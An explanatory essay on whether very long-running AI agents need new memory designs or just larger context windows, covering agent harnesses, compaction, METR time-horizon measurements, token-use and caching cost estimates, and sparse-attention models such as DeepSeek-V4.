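# Do very long-running AI agents need new memory architectures, or only larger context windows?

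## What is a long horizon, and where can an agent keep its memory?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it reaches its goal or gives up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agents can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and developers would like them to keep going for months. But a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a long enough run will overflow a window of any size. Some researchers think that larger windows, used better, will delay the overflow long enough that it stops mattering. Others think an agent needs a memory outside the window, which it writes to as it works and reads from when it needs to. Still others doubt that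 notes of any kind can replace learning, and want models that keep changing after training.

### Two readings of the question

The phrase "new memory architecture" covers two claims, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

One is a claim about software. The model stays as it is, and engineers build software around it that carries information from one stretch of work to the next. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, argues that long runs need durable sessions and a memory that can be repaired, as well as a capable model. Osmani gives the usual argument for this approach in *Long-running Agents*. Even a window of a million tokens fills up (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word), and accuracy drops well before the window is full. Osmani adds that a 24-hour run will not fit into any window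 on the field's roadmap.

The other claim is about models. On this view, today's networks are unsuited to long-running agents, however good the software around them, and such agents need a network with built-in memory. That memory could be an internal state that carries over as the model runs, or weights that keep changing while it runs. (Weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model behaves.) Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, traces this idea to Memory Networks and Neural Turing Machines, designs from 2014 and 2015 in which a network learned to read from a store attached to it.

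Evidence for the software claim can easily be mistaken for evidence about models. If a folder of notes lets an agent finish tasks twice as long, that is a success for memory software. If anything, it weakens the case for a new kind of model, since an ordinary one succeeded with the folder. If the folder doesn't help, the model may need to learn from its work in some deeper way, or the notes may have been badly kept.

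### The loop, the window and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of its working folder, and the user's request. The prompt is converted to tokens, and the model responds with new tokens that form either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints the current README. For a tool call, Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

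The model keeps no record of the previous call, so Codex has to resend the history each time, and every prompt contains the whole of the one before it. The model can use only what is in the prompt or in its weights. Because the prompt keeps growing and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, the prompt can reach the limit of the context window, which covers both the model's input and its output.

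Codex deals with this by compaction. When the token count passes a threshold, it frees space by replacing the conversation so far with something shorter. Early versions used a prose summary. OpenAI's newer method returns an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users can't read this item to see what was left out.

The software that does all this is the harness. According to Kundel (2026), in *Codex, Behind the Harness*, it assembles the context, exposes tools, manages their execution and carries state from one interaction to the next. It may also start subagents, which are further agents that each do part of the task in their own context window. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, report a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better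 harness. So when an agent loses track of its task on day three, it is hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused the failure. Chen and colleagues count this among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

One argument for larger windows is that some of what looks like memory architecture may turn out to be a workaround for one model's flaw. Engineers build a harness around what they believe a model cannot do, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these beliefs go out of date as models improve. Its example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the context and start afresh.

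### Three places to keep information

An agent can keep information in its context, in an external store, or in its weights. These places differ in how long and how exactly they preserve it.

The context holds text verbatim until compaction replaces it or the session (one continuous period of work) ends. The next session starts blank. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Even when a fact is in the window, the model may not use it. Du notes that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. Overall accuracy also tends to fall as the context gets longer. This degradation is better known as "context rot", the name Osmani uses.

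An external store is anything the agent writes outside the window, such as a notes file, a log or a database. It lasts until someone deletes it. A raw log is as exact as the original context, while a summary is only as exact as its writer made it. The model can't use anything in the store until the harness finds the relevant piece and copies it into the window, which is called retrieval, so the store can't replace the window. The agent can fail to write down the right thing, or fail to find it later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that the agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Du expects storage to scale to years of history without much trouble, and sees the bottleneck in separating useful records from those that are merely similar to the question.

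Weights last as long as anyone runs that version of the model, and they take up no room in the context window. But they are the least exact of the three. Training blends each example into numbers the model also uses for everything else, so nobody can look up a single entry, correct it, or be sure of having removed it. In ordinary use the weights do not change, even over a month of work. Continual learning in the strict sense aims to make them change as the agent works.

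Sources differ on which of these three places they call "memory". Du calls the contents of the window "working memory". Anthropic's definition is narrower. As the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 relays it in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), it covers what Claude learns from experience and retains across sessions, and excludes changes to the weights, anything learned within one conversation, and compaction. An agent with an endless window and no notes would have an excellent memory in Du's sense but none in Anthropic's. Some of the disagreement over whether agents "need memory" is only about which definition to use.

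Du also writes the agent loop as a pair of equations, which help to pin the positions down:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with weights $\theta$. $M_t$ is the memory so far, $R$ reads from it, and $g_t$ stands for the current goals. After the action, $U$ updates the memory using the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$.

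An agent that relies on its window alone is a special case, in which $U$ only appends and $R$ returns the entire history. Du thinks appending is not enough, and that a good $U$ also has to summarise, remove duplicates, settle contradictions and sometimes delete. Memory software improves $R$ and $U$ but keeps $\theta$ fixed. Proposals for a new kind of model either let $\theta$ change from step to step or move part of $M$ inside $\pi$.

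### How long is a long task?

The usual measure for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, typically 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and keeps the current definition in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

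To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so that one very slow person does not swamp the rest. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

and crosses 50% where $\ln t = a/b$, which makes the 50% horizon $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/b}$. An agent whose success rate tails off gently (a small $b$) therefore has an 80% horizon far below its 50% one.

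An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

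The time horizon is a statement about human working time. Three other quantities often get mixed up with it.

METR measures the horizon in human time, and says it is not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, often writing code in one go where a person would go back and forth. David Rein of METR, in Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, offered the number of actions as one intuition for what human time is meant to capture, but called it "mushy" and hard to pin down. A task can also take people a long time without requiring many actions. One of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, and Rein describes it as requiring expertise more than long chains of action. The survey by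 Chen and colleagues instead defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires.

The last quantity is the number of tokens, and it is the only one of the four that counts against the context window. A single command that prints a huge log can use up more of the window than fifty small edits, while an agent that waits overnight for a test suite uses almost no tokens. So we can't infer from a one-week horizon how large a window the agent needed, because it may have done the "week" of work in an afternoon, inside a single context. We can't infer it from the length of Osmani's 24-hour run either, because whether a day's work overflows a window depends on how many tokens the agent consumes per hour and how many of them it needs to keep.

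By METR's test, a task is long when its later parts depend on its earlier parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand parallel calls to a model, could share them out. METR says the same of finding needles in a haystack of ten million words. Its example of a properly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix turns up new problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried". The question about memory is how the later work gets what it needs from the earlier work.

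METR's own tasks, however, leave out much of this dependence. They are self-contained so that people and agents start equal, and METR advises readers to think of the human in the comparison as a new hire or freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster. An agent can therefore be given a long time horizon without having to build on what it learned a week earlier.

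### A month with one codebase

The running example is an agent that maintains a codebase for a month. It fixes bugs, updates libraries and adds features as requests come in, over dozens of sessions. It has to carry four things forward.

The first is its goal and the constraints on it. These are short, but they must be kept word for word. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and repeatedly summarises its history to save space. On day one, somebody tells it never to call the production database directly. The instruction may well survive the first round of summaries, but repeated summarising tends to drop rare details like this one. By the third round, at the end of the week, the instruction is gone and the agent calls the database. Du's numbers are illustrative, but Du says the failure mirrors reported problems with deployed coding assistants.

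It must also carry the state of the work, including which features are finished, which tests fail, and how far a half-done migration has got. The codebase records much of this, as do version control and issue trackers, which programmers used long before they had agents. But the files do not show intent, so a half-written module looks much like an abandoned one. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure of agents on long tasks.

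An agent also needs to remember what it has already tried. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that rereads the same README on Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The code is a poor record of these attempts because the failed ones usually leave no trace in it. Attempts also pile up quickly, and most will never matter again.

Finally, an agent needs to retain skill. After a month, a human maintainer knows which tests fail at random, which module breaks when somebody changes the login code, and roughly where to look first. An agent can write some of this down as rules or working code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stored each routine it had verified as a runnable program and reused it later. Goals, state and past attempts are facts about one project, so text can hold them if the agent records them correctly and finds them again. It is less clear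 that skill consists of facts, and much of the case for changing the model's weights depends on how much skill can't be written down.

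## How far have agents got with the memory they have now?

Today's agents have fixed weights, a context window, and whatever notes their harness keeps. With these, they have progressed since early 2023 from software tasks that take a person a few minutes to ones that take about a working week. Most of the evidence comes from METR, whose figures become less reliable as the tasks get longer.

### From minutes to a working week

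In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its test with 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The best model it re-tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours.

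METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these rates. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than on the old one and GPT-5's was 55% higher, which makes the measured growth faster although the models had not changed.

The suite soon ran short of tasks that were hard enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The fitted curve is poorly constrained because there were so few failures on the longest tasks. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview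 to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The human times in the new suite are again mostly estimates.

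ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human task times matter. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. We therefore know how fast horizons are growing better than how long they are, though ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias in the growth rate from stronger people attempting the harder tasks.

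### Horizons beside windows

The table sets METR's horizons beside the largest context window that each developer offered with the model.

| Model | Released | Context window (tokens) | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (32k version) | March 2023 | 32,768 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128,000 | 5 min | 3–10 min |
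| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 200,000 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 2 h | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 400,000 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200,000 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1,000,000 (beta) | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about ninetyfold and the context window about sixfold. Some of the horizon's growth took little improvement, since Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. But the horizon also grew faster than the window in the later rows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months apart by the same developer, both had a window of 200,000 tokens, but Opus 4.5 had a horizon five times as long. Conversely, GPT-4 Turbo had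 four times the window of GPT-4 and practically the same horizon.

The length of tasks agents can complete has kept growing faster than context windows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a window of 200,000 tokens and could handle tasks an hour long. GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks that last a working week, and a window that had grown in proportion would hold eight million tokens. Osmani's example of a large window holds one million, which Google already offered with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

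Window size was probably not the limit on tasks of up to a few hours. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stopped because its window was full, a successor with the same window could hardly have got five times as far without some way around the overflow. This doesn't show that the same window is enough for longer tasks, because a window with room to spare on a one-hour task may be far too small for a forty-hour one.

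### Did the tasks fit?

Suppose an agent uses $k$ tokens for every hour that a task would take a person. A task of $h$ human hours then fits into a window of $W$ tokens if

$$k h \le W.$$

A task at Opus 4.5's horizon fits into 200,000 tokens if $k$ is below about 37,500. A forty-hour task fits into a million tokens if $k$ is below 25,000, or very roughly 2,500 lines of code and program output per hour of human work. An agent might stay below that limit on a task that is long because it demands expertise, such as METR's problem with the MD5 hash. It could easily exceed the limit if it has to read much of a large codebase and rerun the tests after every change.

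$k$ also depends on the model. If newer models waste fewer steps, a window of the same size holds more hours of human work with each release, so horizons can grow without a larger window.

When a run overflows the context window, the outcome depends on the harness. METR chooses a harness for each model from a list that includes ReAct (a plain loop of reasoning and acting) and the commercial tools Claude Code and Codex. Codex compacts its history, so a run can continue well after its first window fills. The measured horizon then reflects both the model and a simple kind of memory software. METR also sets a token limit for each run and checks whether the model had enough tokens, but that limit covers the whole run and is separate from the window.

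There is a little evidence about how much the harness contributed. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working through repeated compaction. On METR's older suite, its horizon was 173 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5, but the confidence intervals overlap so widely that the difference may be noise, and the models differ in other ways too. METR also compared its own testing infrastructure, Vivaria, with Inspect, the open-source framework that replaced it. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on one and 270 on the other. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, which METR took as a sign that these models were somewhat sensitive to the harness. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of compaction. That would require running one model on the same long tasks with compaction on and off, or with its window cut to a quarter.

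### What training contributed

If neither the window nor the harness explains most of the growth, training is the likeliest explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best where a program can check the answer, as with METR's software tasks.

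Some of this practice may have closely resembled the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the task collection behind much of METR's suite has published descriptions, and that many of the tasks that take a few hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could generate or buy practice material of those kinds. If developers did so, part of the growth reflects familiarity with these types of task, and the horizon would be shorter on unfamiliar work.

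Still, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, fell far short. Progress so far that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several very large training runs.

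Developers train a model on long tasks before release, and what it learns is stored in its weights. The growth in horizons shows how much an ordinary model can do with this kind of training, but it does not show whether an agent on a long job would do better still if its weights could change as it worked.

### Does a month of work need a month-long horizon?

Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the measure will stay meaningful beyond a few weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among people, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has separable parts, but they keep affecting one another. Several people can work on a month-long project at once, and even a person working alone may benefit from a design document and a list of tickets. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are really collections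 of tasks that take a few weeks each.

If that were true without exception, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide the work and others would do the pieces. With good records, no single agent would have to hold the whole project in mind, so the context window would only need to be big enough for one piece. Everything else would depend on the records, which is a strong form of the software claim.

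Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit a lot from an understanding of the whole that never gets written into the tickets, and splitting a six-month project into tasks that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and will do tedious work, so they can keep far more documentation than human teams do. Cotra therefore thinks the approach might still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

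The agent that maintains a codebase for a month fits this description fairly well, because it gets dozens of requests and most are small enough for one window. It runs into trouble when handling a request correctly depends on knowing why a choice was made three weeks earlier, and nobody wrote the reason down.

### Where feedback is slow or unclear

The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links results like these to how models learn, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

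Models are improving here too. METR rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These tasks are too few to support a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

A shortage of memory explains only some of this. A philosophical argument takes up a tiny fraction of a modern context window, so a model that scores one badly has not run out of room. Memory may matter more for designing a useful evaluation. A researcher at METR knows which designs the group has already tried and what its next study needs, and an outsider with excellent judgement could still fail without that knowledge. A good file of past projects might help an agent design evaluations, but it is hard to see how it would help with philosophy.

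### Real work inside AI companies

In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) combines OpenAI's data with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and concludes that agents' horizons on real work are far shorter than the famous charts suggest.

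Naam uses time horizons at the 80% success level. The best models have a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. When Naam uses projections for the same models that the companies used, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than projected between June and October.

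These ratios need care because the large numbers are estimates of the horizons METR might have found, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. We also cannot directly compare 12 minutes at 80% success with a working week at 50%. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is $4^{1/b}$ times the 80% horizon, where $b$ is the curve's steepness. This steepness is likely to be small on messy work, where success depends on many things besides length. With $b = 0.5$, the factor is 16, so 12 minutes at 80% corresponds to more than three hours at 50%. Impossible requests, one of the objections Naam answers, could distort the 12-minute figure further. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible for reasons unrelated to length, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

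Even with those allowances, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a shortfall without using horizons. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's index.

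When an agent fails at a task that takes an employee ten minutes, an overflowing context window is an unlikely cause unless the agent has to read a great deal first. It may well have to, because the employee can be that fast after months of working on the project. METR times newcomers, who might need three hours for work that takes an insider ten minutes. If OpenAI and Google count the insider's time, some of Naam's gap comes from this difference in whose time is measured.

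That difference is about memory, since the insider differs from the newcomer largely in what they have learned on the job. But missing background is only one possible cause of the shortfall. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. An agent could write code that passes every test and still leave out the documentation, however much it remembered.

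METR's horizons don't measure how much the missing background matters, because the agent and the person both start METR's tasks as newcomers. They also don't measure how well an agent remembers what it learned in earlier tasks. METR runs each agent six times on every task, but the runs are independent, so an agent can't use what it learned in one run in the next.

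## What would it cost to keep the whole history in the context window?

An agent with its whole history in the window would need no notes or summaries, and would never have to guess which facts it will need later. But the model must have every earlier token available each time it writes a new one. For an agent that works around the clock for a month, that probably means more than 100 million tokens.

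### How many tokens does an agent produce?

Token totals in run logs usually overstate the length of the history greatly, because they count it again each time the harness resends it to the model. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of agent and model on 20 software tasks that would take experts 40 to 400 hours. The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the largest 877 million, including resent history. Over the 1,300 runs, the models took in 36.3 billion tokens but wrote only 192.7 million, or about 148,000 per run.

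A context window fills with new tokens, meaning the text the model writes plus the files and program output it reads for the first time. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) counts these separately. Its coding agents processed about 186 million tokens per run, of which 13 million were new, and 94.1% of the input was repeated. If the 13 million includes the text the agents wrote, they read roughly five new tokens for each one they wrote.

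Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a longer job, in which 16 agents worked on a compiler for two weeks and wrote 140 million tokens. That is 625,000 tokens per agent per day if all of them ran throughout. If each agent also received five new input tokens for every token it wrote, its history would grow by 3.75 million tokens a day.

The true figure could be higher. Carlini reports 2 billion input tokens and a bill of just under $20,000. Desai and colleagues list prices for the next version of the model of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the reported input and output would cost only $13,500. The count therefore probably leaves out repeated input, which providers bill separately. If so, most of the 2 billion tokens were new to the session that read them, and each agent read 9.6 million new tokens per day.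 But each of the nearly 2,000 sessions started with an empty context window and had to reread the project, which an agent with its full history could largely avoid.

| Tokens per agent | Written by the model | With five new input tokens per token written | With all of Carlini's input counted as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 26,000 | 156,000 | 400,000 |
| Day | 0.6 million | 3.75 million | 9.6 million |
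| Week | 4.4 million | 26 million | 67 million |
| 30 days | 19 million | 113 million | 287 million |

The middle column is the best guess, and it could easily be off by a factor of three. Desai and colleagues gave their agents time limits of two to ten hours. If the agents used all of that time, they wrote between 15,000 and 74,000 tokens an hour, a range that includes Carlini's 26,000. An agent that worked only eight hours a day on weekdays would produce about a quarter of these weekly and monthly totals.

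The largest context window in Desai and colleagues' list of models is one million tokens. On the middle estimate, an agent fills it in about six and a half hours and would fill it more than a hundred times in a month of continuous work.

Tasks that take a long time for a person but not for an agent produce much shorter histories. Assuming the same ratio of reading to writing, the average run in *SWE-Marathon* produced about 900,000 new tokens, which would just fit in the window, although no combination solved more than 30% of the tasks and many agents stopped too early. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a job it thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At 156,000 tokens an hour, that run's history would be about 2.2 million tokens. A somewhat larger window would hold it, but the agent that maintains a codebase for a month would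 need a far larger one.

### What attention does with all those tokens

Almost all current language models are transformers, which draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each layer of the network, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token. The query $q$ encodes what to look for, the key $k$ what the token can be matched on, and the value $v$ the information it passes on. To process token $t$, the model compares its query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

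$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r=1}^{t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. For example, if the agent is about to call a function, the query may match the keys of the tokens that define it, and those tokens' values then dominate the average. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

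Each attention head compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it, so the millionth token takes a million comparisons per head. A text of $n$ tokens takes $n(n+1)/2$ in total, which grows with the square of the length. Going from one million tokens to 100 million multiplies the attention work by 100 for the next token and by 10,000 for the whole text. The rest of the network does the same amount of work per token at any length.

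The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the model can store them. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, liken this store, the key-value cache, to the cache of a processor, which keeps recently used data close at hand. It saves the model from computing the keys and values again, though not from the comparisons. It also takes up a lot of memory:

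$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times b \times n$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ the dimension of each head, $b$ the bytes per number, and $n$ the number of tokens.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek documents in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 61 layers. DeepSeek compares its cache with that of a common design that has 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number. With that design, a 61-layer model needs

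$$2 \times 61 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 249{,}856 \text{ bytes per token.}$$

One agent's cache would take up 250 gigabytes at a million tokens and 25 terabytes at 100 million. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache would fill more than three of these chips at a million tokens and more than 300 at 100 million. The model's weights would need additional memory.

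### Paying for the same tokens again

Without caching, the provider would have to process the full resent history at every call and would charge for it each time. Providers avoid this by keeping the key-value cache between calls. When a new request begins with text that has already been processed, the provider loads the stored keys and values for that text and computes only the rest.

Caching works very well for agents. *TokTier* (2026) cites a public trace of autonomous coding agents in which 94.2% of the input came from the cache. According to *Agentic-imodels* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached input. At those rates, caching cuts the input bill by roughly 85%, not counting the extra fee some providers charge for writing to the cache. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) measures agents by their output alone, because with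 caching the time spent generating output matters most.

That holds for the short runs of today, but a tenth of a very large number is still large. The median call in the trace adds 3,800 characters, or somewhat under a thousand tokens. An agent that adds 3.75 million tokens a day in steps of this size makes about 3,950 calls, one every 22 seconds, and each call reads everything before it. Simon Willison, a software developer, lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A tenth of the input price is 80 cents. If Anthropic charged the same rates for a window of any size, one agent would cost:

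| | Day | Week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input and output | $50 | $350 | $1,500 |
| Cached history, read again at each call | $5,900 | $290,000 | $5.3 million |

Taking fewer, larger steps or using a smaller window would reduce the figure in the second row proportionally. With a million-token window that is emptied each time it fills, the cached reads would cost about $47,000 a month. Carlini's agents, which used a cheaper model and started afresh about nine times a day, cost about $90 per agent per day in total.

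The cache also has to last until the next call. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that Anthropic prices cache storage by how long it lasts, and uses the five-minute rate in its own analysis. If an agent waited overnight for a test suite, its cache would expire, and processing its history again at full price would cost $8 for a million tokens or $900 for a month's worth. DeepSeek keeps the main part of its cache on disk or in ordinary server memory for at least 72 hours, so it could last through a weekend pause.

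### Reading only part of the context

The prices above assume that each token costs the same to read regardless of context length. That assumption doesn't hold for newer models with sparse attention, which store the whole context but read only the parts that look relevant.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes one way to reduce the computing and memory that a long context needs. In about half of V4-Pro's layers, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small scoring network, the indexer, then compares the current token with all the entries at low precision, which takes little computing. The model applies full attention only to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries and the 128 most recent tokens. In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% as much computing per token and needs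 10% as much cache as its predecessor V3.2, which already used sparse attention.

Merging also loses detail, since one entry can hardly preserve 128 tokens word for word. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) merges less. Half of its 40 layers keep a separate entry for every token, and the others merge at most two. It saves memory instead by letting groups of layers share one cache and by storing most numbers in four bits. The main cache then takes 890 bytes per token, while the company's first model needed 437 times as much.

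| Cache for one agent | Per token | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | 389,000 bytes | 389 GB | 39 TB |
| 61 layers, common design | 249,856 bytes | 250 GB | 25 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5,000 bytes | 5 GB | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB | 89 GB |

The last column is an extrapolation, because both V4 models have a context limit of a million tokens. A month of history in V4.1-Flash's format would still nearly fit on a single H100, so GPU memory is a much weaker objection to keeping the whole history in context than it was two years ago.

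Long contexts also take less computation than they used to. When the context grows 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation for each token it writes. The indexer in one layer picks out about 16,000 promising positions, and indexers in later layers search only among those. But four of the 40 layers still score the entire context. If their work accounts for the extra quarter and grows in proportion to length, a context of 100 million tokens would take about 26 times as much computation per token as one of 4,000. Total computation therefore still grows with the square of the length eventually, but this growth dominates only at much greater lengths. Only designs that compress the past into a fixed-size state avoid it, and they can lose details.

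Sparse attention also depends on the indexer. If the indexer gives a low score to a line the agent needs from three weeks ago, the model won't read that line, even though it is in the window. An agent that searches its notes with the wrong keyword fails in much the same way. But DeepSeek trains the indexer with the rest of the model, and the model searches again for every token it writes.

### Windows of 10 million tokens and more

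A model also has to be trained to use positions that far apart. DeepSeek started training V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens and moved to a million only after three quarters of the training data. So far, claims of much larger windows have been based on less thorough training or on narrow tests.

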